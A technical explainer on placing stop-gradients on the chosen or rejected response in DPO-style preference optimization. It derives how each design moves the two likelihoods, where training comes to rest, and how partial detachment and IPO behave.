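# Stop-gradient on chosen and rejected responses in preference optimization of language models

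## The DPO loss, its gradient and the stop-gradient operation

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a human or an AI rater preferred one response in each pair. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed the method as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then trains the language model to score well on it. Developers adopted DPO quickly. Lambert's textbook chapter, *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

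Each DPO training example contains a preferred and a rejected response. The gradient of the loss has one term that raises the probability of the preferred response and another that lowers the probability of the rejected one. A stop-gradient is a small code change that removes either term without changing the value of the loss. Whether this is a good idea depends on how each term affects the model.

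### Pairs, models and log-probabilities

The prompt is x, the chosen response (the one the rater preferred) is y_w, and the rejected response is y_l. The policy, π_θ, is the model being trained, and θ stands for its parameters. The loss measures how far the policy has moved from a frozen reference model, π_ref. The reference model usually comes from supervised fine-tuning, which is ordinary training on example answers, and the policy starts as a copy of it.

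A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product of token probabilities, as Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, write it, and the log-probability is a sum:

log π_θ(y | x) = Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here y_t is the t-th token and y_<t is everything before it. The sum can be large in magnitude. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a log-probability of about −69. Standard DPO weights every token in the sum equally, whether or not it influenced the rater's verdict. *GAW-PO* (2026) instead gives each token of the rejected response its own weight.

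### The loss

The log-ratio of a response is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. It is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. The margin m compares the two log-ratios:

m = β { [log π_θ(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_w | x)] − [log π_θ(y_l | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x)] }

The DPO loss for one pair is

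L = −log σ(m), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The constant β is positive. Rafailov and colleagues set it to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for a summarization task.

The formula follows from the RLHF objective and the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. RLHF maximizes the policy's expected reward minus β times its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, where KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For any reward function r, the exact solution is a policy proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives β times the log-ratio of this optimal policy to the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model puts the probability that a rater prefers y_w to y_l at σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). The prompt term is the same for both responses, so it cancels and leaves σ(m). The loss −log σ(m)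 is therefore the negative log-likelihood of the rater's choice.

A drawback of the cancellation is that the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. The loss falls as the chosen response's log-ratio rises relative to the rejected one's, but adding the same amount to both leaves it unchanged.

### The gradient

The gradient takes two steps. The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m), because σ′ = σ(1 − σ) and 1 − σ(m) = σ(−m). The gradient of m with respect to the parameters is β times the difference of the two log-probability gradients, since the reference terms are constants. The chain rule multiplies them:

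∇L = −βσ(−m) [ ∇log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l | x) ]

Gradient descent moves the parameters against this vector, so one term in the brackets pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and the other pushes that of the rejected response down. Both terms are multiplied by the same weight, βσ(−m). Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, write this weight as β(1 − a), where a is the value of the sigmoid, and attach it to each term separately, which makes the symmetry clear. The main text of the DPO paper is the version to check this formula against, because the appendix reverses the sign inside σ, which would make the weight grow with the margin.

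At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so m = 0 for every pair and σ(−m) is exactly 1/2, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes in its derivation. At m = 3 it has dropped to 1/(1 + e³), about 0.047, less than a tenth of its initial value. With β = 0.1 the full shared weight falls from 0.05 to 0.0047. A pair that the policy orders badly, at m = −3, gets σ(3), about 0.95. DPO thus spends most of its effort on pairs it still has wrong and eases off on the rest, though it never quite stops. (A margin of 3 is a long way to go: at β = 0.1 the two log-ratios must differ by 30, which over a few hundred tokens is a shift of roughly a tenth per token.)

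The shared weight depends on both responses. A large fall in the rejected log-probability widens the margin, which reduces the weight on the chosen response's gradient even if the chosen log-probability has not risen. Applying a stop-gradient to one response's term can preserve this coupling, whereas deleting the term from the loss removes it.

### What a stop-gradient does

Software for training neural networks works in two passes. The forward pass computes the value of the loss; the backward pass applies the chain rule to find out how each parameter should change. A stop-gradient, written sg, acts as the identity on the way forward and returns zero on the way back:

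sg(f) = f, ∇sg(f) = 0.

The stop-gradient operation is `detach()` in PyTorch and `stop_gradient` in TensorFlow. According to PyTorch's *torch.Tensor.detach* page, `detach()` returns a new tensor that is cut off from the current computation graph and never requires a gradient.

Using a stop-gradient to hold one side of a comparison fixed predates DPO. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017) trains an encoder together with a codebook of vectors. Its loss includes the squared distance between an encoder output and a codebook vector twice, once with a stop-gradient on the output and once with a stop-gradient on the codebook vector. The two distances are equal, but the first term updates only the codebook and the second only the encoder. A coefficient sets their relative strength.

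For a preference pair the change is just as small. Let `pi_w` and `pi_l` be the policy's log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response, and `ref_w` and `ref_l` those of the reference model:

```python
# symmetric design: both log-probabilities receive gradient
m = beta * ((pi_w - ref_w) - (pi_l - ref_l))

# rejected-detached design: only the chosen one does
m = beta * ((pi_w - ref_w) - (pi_l.detach() - ref_l))

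# chosen-detached design: only the rejected one does
m = beta * ((pi_w.detach() - ref_w) - (pi_l - ref_l))

loss = -F.logsigmoid(m).mean()
```

All three versions compute the same loss for the same parameters and batch, but their gradients differ. Detaching the rejected response leaves only −βσ(−m)∇log π_θ(y_w | x), while detaching the chosen response leaves only +βσ(−m)∇log π_θ(y_l | x). In both cases, the weight βσ(−m) is the same as in DPO at those parameters.

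An expression containing a stop-gradient is not strictly a function, as *Smooth markets* (2020) points out, because its value no longer determines its gradient. Shen, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads*, call the resulting update a semi-gradient because it differentiates some occurrences of the model and treats the others as constants. A semi-gradient need not be the gradient of any loss, and in the rejected-detached design it is not. If the two log-probabilities are treated as free variables, the gradient along the chosen one changes when the rejected one changes, because m contains both, while the gradient along the rejected one is zero everywhere. No smooth function has such partial derivatives. Training with a one-sided design is therefore not gradient descent on the loss as written, and guarantees that assume it is do not carry over.

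That is a reason for care but hardly an objection in itself. Shen and colleagues also study MeanFlow, a method for training image generators in which the correct solution is a stationary point of training only with the stop-gradient. Whether the operation helps or hurts depends on the particular loss.

### Where the stop-gradient stands

Papers on preference optimization use sg in several places, but it makes a loss one-sided in the sense above only when applied to the log-probability of a response, as in the code.

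**The shared weight** is another candidate, and here the stop-gradient turns out to change nothing. Suppose a designer drops the logarithm and the sigmoid and writes the update directly as a frozen weight times a log-probability difference:

L′ = −sg(βσ(−m)) · [ log π_θ(y_w | x) − log π_θ(y_l | x) ]

The backward pass treats the weight as a constant, so the gradient of L′ is −βσ(−m) times the difference of the two log-probability gradients, which matches the DPO gradient term for term. L′ and L differ in value and in their second derivatives, but an optimizer that uses only first derivatives takes the same steps on both. A "detached preference weight" of this form is therefore a rewriting of DPO rather than a new method.

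The stop-gradient on the weight makes the rewritten loss equivalent to the original. Leaving it out of the product form produces a different and worse loss. If log-ratios replace the log-probabilities, which adds only constants to the bracket, the product becomes −mσ(−m). Its derivative is −σ(−m)[1 − mσ(m)], which changes sign at a margin of about 1.28. Beyond that point, training would push the margin back down.

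A designer can also detach **a multiplying coefficient** that is not part of DPO. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) computes a gate from the current token probabilities of the rejected response, using either their geometric mean or a low quantile, and applies it to weaken the push on responses that are already improbable. The stop-gradient applies only to the gate, so the rejected log-probability still receives a gradient, though a smaller one. This is attenuation, which means multiplying one side by a factor below one.

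*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) adds a penalty on a third response, the reference model's greedy answer, and multiplies it by a detached coefficient. This coefficient turns the penalty on only when the policy assigns a higher probability to the rejected response than to the chosen one. Its formula applies sg to both log-probabilities, but the DPO part of the loss stays fully symmetric. Such coefficients are detached because, by the product rule, the gradient of the coefficient times the penalty would otherwise include a term that changes the coefficient. Training could then lower the loss by changing the coefficient instead of reducing the penalty itself.

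The last place for a stop-gradient is **a regularizing or baseline term**. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) subtracts from the margin a term that compares the policy's drift from the reference model along each response. The drift is the KL divergence at every token position, summed over the response. The second version of the method detaches the drift along the chosen response, because its gradient would tend to increase that drift, and keeps the gradient through the drift along the rejected response. Although the formula applies sg to a quantity labelled y_w, this is not a chosen-detached design, because the chosen log-probability still contributes gradient to the update.

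Most `detach()` calls in DPO code are none of these. In the code that Rafailov and colleagues print, and in Lambert's version of it, `detach()` is applied only to the "rewards", which are β times the log-ratios and are used for logging. Removing the call would not change training.

### Detaching and deleting

Detaching a term removes its gradient but keeps its value, while deleting it removes both. The two are easy to confuse because either one can stop the rejected response, for example, from directly updating the parameters, but they train the chosen response at different strengths.

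If β = 0.1 and training has brought the chosen log-ratio to +10 and the rejected log-ratio to −20, the margin is 3. In the rejected-detached design, the push on the chosen response is scaled by σ(−3), or 0.047, as in ordinary DPO. Deleting the rejected log-ratio from the loss reduces the margin to 1 and raises the factor to σ(−1), or 0.27, which makes the push almost six times as strong. The factor then no longer reflects how far the policy has separated the pair. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses also removes the shared weight, so every chosen response counts fully no matter how well the model has learned it.

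The difference between detaching and deleting is even larger for the shared weight. Detaching it leaves DPO intact, while deleting it leaves a loss that raises log π_θ(y_w | x) and lowers log π_θ(y_l | x) at constant strength. Rafailov and colleagues tried this loss as a baseline called "unlikelihood" and found that it produced meaningless text on harder tasks. When asked to summarize Reddit posts, the model repeated the word "when" repeatedly. They print only two such samples and left the baseline out of their summarization and dialogue comparisons, so this is more an illustration than a measurement. It is still consistent with the formula, because without a weight that shrinks as the margin grows, the loss keeps pushing log π_θ(y_l | x) down just as strongly.

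### Two terms for what can go wrong

Likelihood displacement occurs when the chosen response's probability falls during training even though the margin grows. Razin and colleagues, who introduced the term, test for it by comparing the average log-probability of the chosen responses before and after a training run that lowered the loss.

In the squeezing effect, probability moves to already likely outputs when training pushes an unlikely response down. Ren and Sutherland prove for a simple classifier that the label being pushed down loses probability and the most likely other label gains probability.

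Displacement is an outcome visible in training logs, and squeezing is one possible mechanism behind it. Some papers, including *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), treat the two as synonyms.

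## What each design does to the two likelihoods

A training step on one preference pair moves both log-probabilities, even if a stop-gradient has removed one of them from the gradient, because both depend on the same parameters. The size of each movement depends on the squared lengths of the two gradients and on their inner product. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives the formulas for DPO and a wider family of losses, and *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a version for raw probabilities. The results below for one-sided designs and the numerical examples are new, derived from the same formulas, and a reader can check most of them with a calculator.

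### One step of training

Let w be the gradient of log π_θ(y_w | x), l the gradient of log π_θ(y_l | x), and C the learning rate times the shared weight βσ(−m). A symmetric step moves the parameters by C(w − l). Detaching the rejected response leaves a step of Cw, and detaching the chosen response leaves −Cl. To first order, a small step changes a log-probability by the inner product of the step with that log-probability's gradient. In units of C, this gives:

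| Design | Step | Change in log π(y_w) | Change in log π(y_l) | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | w − l | ‖w‖² − w·l | w·l − ‖l‖² | ‖w − l‖² |
| Rejected-detached | w | ‖w‖² | w·l | ‖w‖² − w·l |
| Chosen-detached | −l | −w·l | −‖l‖² | ‖l‖² − w·l |
| Both detached | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap is log π(y_w) − log π(y_l). The margin equals β times the gap plus a constant, so the two rise and fall together.

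The symmetric row is the published result. Yuan and colleagues also give a general form with separate weights on the chosen and rejected gradients, and setting one weight to zero gives the one-sided rows. Each entry in the symmetric row is the sum of the two entries below it, since w − l = w + (−l). If both responses are detached, the preference loss still has a value but no gradient, so any learning must come from another term, such as a supervised loss on the chosen response.

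Only the symmetric design guarantees that a small enough step will not narrow the gap. Yuan and colleagues show that this holds because ‖w − l‖² is never negative. The chosen response's log-probability may still fall, or the rejected response's may rise. The rejected-detached design always raises the chosen response's log-probability, and the chosen-detached design always lowers the rejected response's. In both, the effect on the other response and on the gap depends on the inner product w·l, which is positive when a parameter change that makes one response more likely also makes the other more likely. Yuan and colleagues call this dependence of each response on the other's gradient "gradient entanglement".

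The table assumes plain gradient descent on a single pair. Most real runs use Adam, which rescales each parameter's step according to its recent gradients. If that scaling is held fixed, the table still holds, with every inner product rescaled in the same way. But the scaling changes with the gradients, which differ between designs, so in a real run the entries are a guide to directions more than to step sizes.

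### Displacement and the shrinking margin

In the symmetric design, the chosen response loses probability when w·l > ‖w‖², which is the published condition for displacement in a single step. The same inequality makes the gap shrink in the rejected-detached design, because the two entries in the table are the same expression. The symmetric step w − l changes the chosen log-probability by w·(w − l), and the rejected-detached step w changes the gap by (w − l)·w.

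So a designer who detaches the rejected response to avoid displacement does keep the chosen response from falling. On exactly the pairs where this was needed, however, the margin now moves the wrong way. Suppose that ‖w‖² = 1, ‖l‖² = 4 and w·l = 1.5. A longer rejected gradient is realistic, since Yuan and colleagues report that they often observed one. The changes are then:

| Design | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
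|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | −0.5 | −2.5 | +2.0 |
| Rejected-detached | +1.0 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Chosen-detached | −1.5 | −4.0 | +2.5 |

The rejected-detached step raises the likelihood of both responses, but raises that of the rejected one more. The DPO loss on this pair therefore increases, even though the step came from differentiating that loss. The smaller margin also increases the shared weight, which makes the next step larger. This can continue for a long time when both responses have tiny probabilities, as long texts do, but not forever, because the probabilities of all responses sum to one and a chosen response close to certainty leaves little for the rejected one. The chosen-detached step widens the margin the most and lowers the likelihood of the chosen response three times as fast as ordinary DPO.

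Similarly, when w·l > ‖l‖², the symmetric design raises the likelihood of the rejected response, and the chosen-detached design shrinks the margin. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·l cannot exceed both squared lengths, so at most one of the one-sided designs shrinks the margin for any given pair. This leaves three cases for the symmetric design, which Yuan and colleagues list: the chosen likelihood rises and the rejected one falls, as intended; both fall, the rejected one further; or both rise, the chosen one further.

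Jian and colleagues measured the relevant quantity during a DPO run on Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model. On their probing data, ‖w‖² − w·l started positive and later turned negative, and the chosen log-probability rose slowly before it declined. By the identity above, the change of sign also marks the point from which a rejected-detached step, taken at those parameters, would have begun to narrow the margin. (A model trained with that design from the start would have reached different parameters, so the measurement does not settle what its margin would have done.)

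The guarantee about the gap applies only to log-probabilities. Jian and colleagues state a version for raw probabilities, but it does not follow from their update formula when w·l is positive. If the chosen response in the example is ten times as likely as the rejected one, a symmetric step lowers the chosen response's raw probability by twice as much as the rejected one's, because 10 × 0.5 is 5 and 1 × 2.5 is 2.5. The difference between the two probabilities shrinks, even though their ratio still moves in the chosen response's favour.

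### A softmax over three tokens

Those three numbers were picked by hand. In a model small enough to write out in full, the gradients can be computed. Suppose that every response is a single token and that only three tokens exist: the chosen one with probability 0.1, the rejected one with 0.2 and a third with 0.7. The parameters are the logits, the scores that a softmax function exponentiates and normalizes into probabilities. The gradient of a token's log-probability has 1 in that token's position, minus the vector of probabilities:

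w = (0.9, −0.2, −0.7), l = (−0.1, 0.8, −0.7)

It follows that ‖w‖² = 1.34, ‖l‖² = 1.14 and w·l = 0.24. For a unit step (C = 1), the log-probabilities change as follows:

| Design | Chosen (0.1) | Rejected (0.2) | Other (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | +1.10 | −0.90 | +0.10 |
| Rejected-detached | +1.34 | +0.24 | −0.26 |
| Chosen-detached | −0.24 | −1.14 | +0.36 |

All nine signs follow from one rule. A token's log-probability changes by the change in its own logit minus the probability-weighted average change across all logits. A token can therefore lose probability while its logit rises, if the average change is larger.

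The symmetric step changes the logits by (+1, −1, 0). The probability-weighted average of these changes is −0.1, because the rejected token has more probability than the chosen one. Subtracting this average from each logit change gives the change in log-probability. The chosen token gains 1.10, the rejected token loses 0.90, and the third token gains 0.10 although its logit has not moved.

**With the rejected token detached,** the logits change by (+0.9, −0.2, −0.7), and the probability-weighted average change is −0.44. The chosen token's change is far above this average, so its probability rises. The rejected token's logit falls, but by less than the average, so its probability also rises. Only the third token's logit falls by more than the average, and the other two tokens gain the probability it loses.

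**With the chosen token detached,** the logits move by (+0.1, −0.8, +0.7), averaging +0.34. The rejected token becomes less likely, and so does the chosen token, because its logit rises by less than the average. Nearly all of the upward movement goes to the token that was already most likely, which is the squeezing effect.

In this model, w·l equals the sum of the squared probabilities minus the probabilities of the chosen and rejected tokens. If M tokens are equally likely, that gives 1/M − 2/M = −1/M, so raising one token's probability lowers the other's. A theorem by Yuan and colleagues covers this uniform case in a model with a trainable last layer and finds the same negative sign. In the example here, the token with probability 0.7 makes the inner product positive. Their conclusion about DPO still holds without the uniform assumption, at least when the logits are free parameters, because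 ‖w‖² − w·l simplifies to 1 − π(y_w) + π(y_l), which is positive, and ‖l‖² − w·l is positive for the same reason. Symmetric DPO on single tokens with free logits therefore always raises the chosen token's probability and lowers the rejected token's, so displacement requires longer responses or parameters that several outputs share.

The third token matters more to the one-sided designs because of the softmax's normalizing constant. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* derives the DPO update for a model whose log-ratios are linear in a set of features, up to a normalizer. Both responses have the same normalizer, so it cancels in the margin and the step follows the difference between their features. In the three-token model, that difference is (1, −1, 0). Detaching one response leaves the other's normalizer in the gradient, so the step depends on how the model distributes probability over every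 other output.

Jian and colleagues report the symmetric row's pattern of signs in a real model. They asked Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for 11 × 12, sampled 500 responses, and trained it with DPO on five correct and five incorrect ones, excluding the model's most likely output. The average log-probability rose for the correct responses and fell for the incorrect ones, and the log-probability of the excluded output also rose. The experiment used only one arithmetic question, but it shows that the effect in the table's third entry can occur outside toy models.

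With further steps under the rejected-detached update, the rejected token's probability rises only from 0.20 to about 0.215. It starts falling towards zero when the chosen token's probability reaches about 0.21, because by then the third token no longer dominates and w·l has become negative. The length of w also goes to zero as the chosen token approaches certainty, so this update shrinks even without the shared weight. The length of l does not go to zero, and its square is still above 1 when the rejected token's probability has almost vanished. Only the shared weight slows the chosen-detached update, which keeps moving probability to the third token until that weight is very small.

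"Symmetric" refers to log-probabilities throughout. To first order, the symmetric step changes the raw probability of the chosen token by +0.11 and that of the rejected token by −0.18. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the raw probabilities also differ, because each is the shared weight divided by that response's probability, so the derivative for the less likely response is larger in magnitude. *AdaDPO* (2026) draws this distinction and introduces an asymmetry in the logits to enforce balance in raw probabilities.

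### An update without a loss

As shown earlier, the rejected-detached update is not the gradient of any loss if the two log-probabilities are free variables. When the variables are a model's parameters, neither one-sided update is in general the gradient of a loss.

If a vector field is the gradient of a function, its mixed partial derivatives agree: component i changes with parameter j exactly as component j changes with parameter i. For the rejected-detached update, −βσ(−m)w, the second derivatives of log π(y_w) satisfy this condition and drop out of the comparison. The shared weight does not satisfy it, because it also depends on the rejected response. Up to sign, the mismatch is

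β²σ(m)σ(−m) · (w_i l_j − w_j l_i)

and the chosen-detached update has the same bracket. The bracket vanishes for every pair of parameters only if w and l are parallel. In the three-token model, the first two logits give 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.70, so neither one-sided update is the gradient of any loss there. Goldstein, Uppal and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Map Learning via Nongradient Vector Flow*, apply this kind of test to a stop-gradient method for training image generators and reach the same verdict.

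Writing the update as a loss with a stop-gradient does not guarantee that training will make progress. According to *Smooth markets*, any smooth vector field, including one that cycles, is the gradient of some function augmented with stop-gradients. Shen and colleagues warn of such cycles, in which training moves indefinitely without making progress.

A loop cannot occur with a single preference pair. The rejected-detached step is always a positive multiple of w, so it points in the same direction as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response, and log π(y_w) rises throughout. With many pairs, each step is a weighted sum of these directions, with weights that depend on the rejected responses, so the argument no longer rules out a loop. The algebra does not establish whether loops ever occur in preference training.

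Goldstein and colleagues also explain that their stop-gradient is safe because the quantity they detach appears elsewhere in the loss without a stop-gradient, where it learns the correct value. A preference dataset may not offer the same protection. If raters chose a response in one comparison and rejected it in another, the design that detaches rejected responses still trains it through the first comparison. A response that appears only as rejected gets no direct training signal, and its probability changes as a side effect of training on other responses.

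### Where training comes to rest

Suppose raters compare answers A and B to the same prompt many times and prefer A in 70% of comparisons, so the dataset contains the pair in both orders. Let R = π(A)/π(B), let the reference model give both answers equal probability, and set β = 0.1. Training reaches equilibrium when the gradients from the two orders cancel on average.

In DPO they cancel when the model's implied preference, σ(β log R), equals 0.7. Rafailov and colleagues' preference formula gives this condition, and it means that

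R = (7/3)^(1/β) = (7/3)^10 ≈ 4,800.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives a closed-form optimum that yields the same number. A policy trained to this optimum almost never answers B, although 30% of the verdicts favoured it. This is the expected result, because 70% agreement under the Bradley–Terry model corresponds to a reward difference of log(7/3), about 0.85, and dividing by β = 0.1 gives a large difference in log-probability.

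The rejected-detached calculation needs one more fact. With two answers, the gradient of log π(A) is proportional to 1 − π(A) and that of log π(B) to π(A), with the opposite sign. Raising an answer gets harder as it nears certainty. The pushes on A and B balance when

0.7 · σ(−β log R) · π(B) = 0.3 · σ(β log R) · π(A)

The two sigmoids have the ratio R^(−β), so R = (7/3) · R^(−β), which gives R = (7/3)^(1/(1+β)), or about 2.2. Plain fine-tuning on the chosen responses settles at the data frequencies of 0.7 and 0.3, a ratio of about 2.3. The two results are close because the margin at R = 2.2 is only 0.08, so the shared weights for the two orders have barely moved from their starting value and have little effect on the result.

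The reference model also loses most of its influence in the rejected-detached design. Suppose it makes A ten times less likely than B, a ratio of 0.1. DPO multiplies that ratio by 4,800 and settles at about 480, whereas the rejected-detached update settles at about 1.8, not far from where it stopped before. β controls how far the policy may move from the reference model in DPO, but has very little effect on that distance in the rejected-detached design at β = 0.1.

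The chosen-detached update also has a balance point, at R = (3/7)^(1/(1−β)), or about 0.39 for the default β of 0.1, but training moves away from it. The push that lowers B is proportional to π(A), so it gets stronger as A becomes more likely. R grows without limit above the balance point and falls towards zero below it. This happens for every β below 1.

The chosen-detached design thus drives the probability of A to 1 if A and B start out equally likely. If the reference model gives A a probability below 0.3, however, each step lowers that probability until the model always gives the answer that most raters rejected. This assumes that A and B are the only possible answers. If there are other answers, the update also shifts probability to them, as in the three-token example.

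| Training | Resting ratio, equal reference | Resting ratio, reference 1 to 10 against A |
|---|---|---|
| DPO (symmetric) | 4,800 | 480 |
| Rejected-detached | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Fine-tuning on chosen responses | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Chosen-detached | none; A goes to certainty | none; A goes to zero |

Only the DPO figures rest on published formulas for preference training. The figures for the detached designs are derived here.

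The contrast is weaker in the many datasets that contain only one verdict per pair. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that if A always wins, the optimal DPO ratio is infinite whatever the value of β, and that a true preference rate of 80% can easily look unanimous in a small sample. With a single verdict for A, the rejected-detached update and supervised fine-tuning also push A's probability towards 1, so the designs differ only in how they get there. The calculation is still relevant to such data to the extent that similar prompts with conflicting verdicts share parameters and so act like repeated comparisons.

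Whether 4,800 or 2.2 is the better ratio in the table depends on the designer's aim. The larger ratio is correct for a designer who accepts the Bradley–Terry model and wants the RLHF optimum at β = 0.1. A designer who wants the model's answers to be about as varied as the raters' verdicts would prefer the smaller one. The rejected-detached design is not an implementation of DPO's objective with better training behaviour, because it trains the model toward a different result.

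### Between detached and symmetric

A designer need not choose between full gradient and none. The log-probability of the rejected response can be split into a live part and a detached part:

λ · log π(y_l) + (1 − λ) · sg(log π(y_l)), with λ between 0 and 1.

In the code shown earlier, this takes one more line:

```python
pi_l = lam * pi_l + (1 - lam) * pi_l.detach()
```

The value of this expression is log π(y_l) for every λ, so the margin and the shared weight do not change, but its gradient is λl. *Differentiable Particle Filtering without Modifying the Forward Pass* (2021) gives general rules for manipulating such expressions. Setting λ = 1 gives DPO, and λ = 0 gives the rejected-detached design. Applying the same split to the chosen response interpolates between DPO and the chosen-detached design.

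The step is now C(w − λl). In units of C, it changes the chosen log-probability by ‖w‖² − λ w·l and the rejected one by w·l − λ‖l‖². When w·l is positive, the chosen response rises and the rejected one falls if λ lies between

w·l / ‖l‖² and ‖w‖² / (w·l).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the lower limit is below the upper one unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction. Except in that case, a suitable λ between 0 and 1 exists whenever w·l < ‖l‖². When w·l > ‖l‖², the lower limit is above 1, so the designer has to weaken the chosen gradient instead of the rejected one. In the example with squared lengths 1 and 4, the range is 0.375 to 0.67. At λ = 0.5, the chosen response gains 0.25 and the rejected one loses 0.5, whereas full DPO lowered both and full detachment raised both.

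Yuan and colleagues state the underlying condition for arbitrary weights on the two gradients. They also suggest choosing the weights so that the weighted gradients have equal length, which here means λ = ‖w‖/‖l‖. This ratio always lies between the two limits, but it exceeds 1 when the chosen gradient is longer, in which case the chosen gradient is the one to scale down. A fixed λ is difficult to use in practice because the limits differ from pair to pair and change during training.

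In the three-token model, the chosen token's probability rises for any λ, and the rejected token's probability falls once λ exceeds 0.21. The third token's probability rises only if λ exceeds 0.72. When λ is between 0.21 and 0.72, the chosen token gains probability and both other tokens lose it, which none of the three basic designs achieves from this starting point.

Partial detachment moves the resting point as well. For the 70% example with equal reference probabilities, the pushes balance when (7/3) · R^(−β) = (R + λ)/(1 + λR), and solving this numerically gives:

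| λ | Resting ratio π(A)/π(B) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 1,700 |
| 1 | 4,800 |

Removing even a tenth of the rejected gradient cuts the resting ratio by almost two thirds. Results for a weakened rejected gradient are therefore weak evidence about full detachment, and vice versa.

Published methods use similar schemes but vary the factor. *ACPO* (2026), a method for models that process images and text, scales the rejected gradient by a coefficient clipped to between 0 and 1. Before clipping, the coefficient is the chosen reward minus a target, divided by the rejected reward, where a reward is β times a log-ratio. When the rejected reward is negative, as it usually is, the rejected gradient keeps its full strength while the margin is below the target, weakens once the margin exceeds it, and disappears once the chosen reward alone exceeds it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* also varies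 the factor on the rejected side, using a detached gate.

Unlike a partial stop-gradient, a factor on the rejected log-ratio itself also changes the margin. *GAW-PO* applies its token weights to the rejected log-ratio in this way. In the earlier example with log-ratios of +10 and −20, a weight of one half on the rejected one reduces the margin from 3 to 2 and raises σ(−m) from 0.047 to 0.12. This makes the push on the chosen response two and a half times as strong, whereas a partial stop-gradient would not change it.

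### IPO and the overshot target

DPO's shared weight is always positive, so a rejected-detached update never pushes the chosen response down. This protection belongs to DPO's loss and does not carry over to every other preference loss. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed to prevent the runaway ratios described above, lacks it. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) writes the IPO loss for one pair as

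L = (h − 1/(2τ))²

where h is the chosen log-ratio minus the rejected one and τ plays the part of β. The loss gives h a finite target, 1/(2τ), and penalizes deviations on either side. At τ = 0.1 the target is 5.

The gradient is 2(h − 1/(2τ))(w − l), and its sign flips when h passes the target. Above the target, the symmetric design pushes the chosen response down and the rejected one up. With the rejected response detached, only the −2(h − 1/(2τ))w term of the update remains. It changes the chosen log-probability by −2(h − 1/(2τ))‖w‖² times the learning rate, which is negative above the target. If h has reached 7, training lowers the probability of the response that raters preferred, even if h overshot only because training on other pairs made the rejected response less likely.

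With the three-token gradients, the symmetric design reduces h by 2 by lowering the chosen log-probability by 1.10 and raising the rejected one by 0.90. For the same reduction, the rejected-detached design has to lower the chosen log-probability by about 2.44, because the rejected one also falls by 0.44, which cancels part of the reduction in h.

Conflicting preference labels also change where IPO settles. In the 70% example with τ = 0.1, the published optimum puts symmetric IPO at log R = 2, a ratio of 7.4. The rejected-detached version settles at about log R = 1.8.

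If w·l > ‖w‖², the rejected-detached version of IPO moves h away from its target, 1/(2τ). When h is below the target, a small step raises the chosen response's log-likelihood but raises the rejected one's more, so h falls further. When h is above the target, both log-likelihoods fall, the rejected one's faster, so h rises further. With the same gradients, the symmetric design moves h towards the target from either side, because a small step changes h by −2(h − 1/(2τ))‖w − l‖² times the learning rate.

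## The case for letting both gradients flow

When both gradients flow, minimizing the DPO loss fits the Bradley–Terry model to the raters' choices by finding the policy that makes those choices most probable. The other two designs, which stop the gradient on one response, do not fit a statistical model to the choices.

### The maximum-likelihood argument

Suppose raters compare answers A and B many times and prefer A in a fraction p of the comparisons. Let a and b be the gradients of log π(A) and log π(B), and let m be the margin of A over B. Comparisons that A won contribute pσ(−m)(a − b) to the average DPO step, and comparisons that B won contribute (1 − p)σ(m)(b − a). Leaving out β and the learning rate, the sum is

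[p − σ(m)] (a − b).

The bracket is the observed rate at which A is preferred to B, minus the rate the policy implies. Training pushes A's probability up and B's down when the implied rate is below the observed rate, does the reverse when it is above, and stops when the two are equal.

Rafailov and colleagues note that, under suitable assumptions about the preference data, DPO inherits consistency from the Bradley–Terry model, meaning that its estimates converge to the true values as the data grow. They also prove that writing the reward as β times a log-ratio loses no generality. If the reference model gives every response a positive probability, then for any reward function, exactly one policy has a scaled log-ratio equal to that reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

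At the correct solution, where σ(m) = p, the average step of a one-sided design is p(1 − p)(a + b) if the rejected response is detached, which pushes both answers up, and −p(1 − p)(a + b) if the chosen response is detached, which pushes both down. Neither design stays at the solution unless a + b is zero. In DPO the two pushes cancel exactly, which is why the rejected-detached design came to rest at a ratio of 2.2 in the earlier example and DPO at 4,800.

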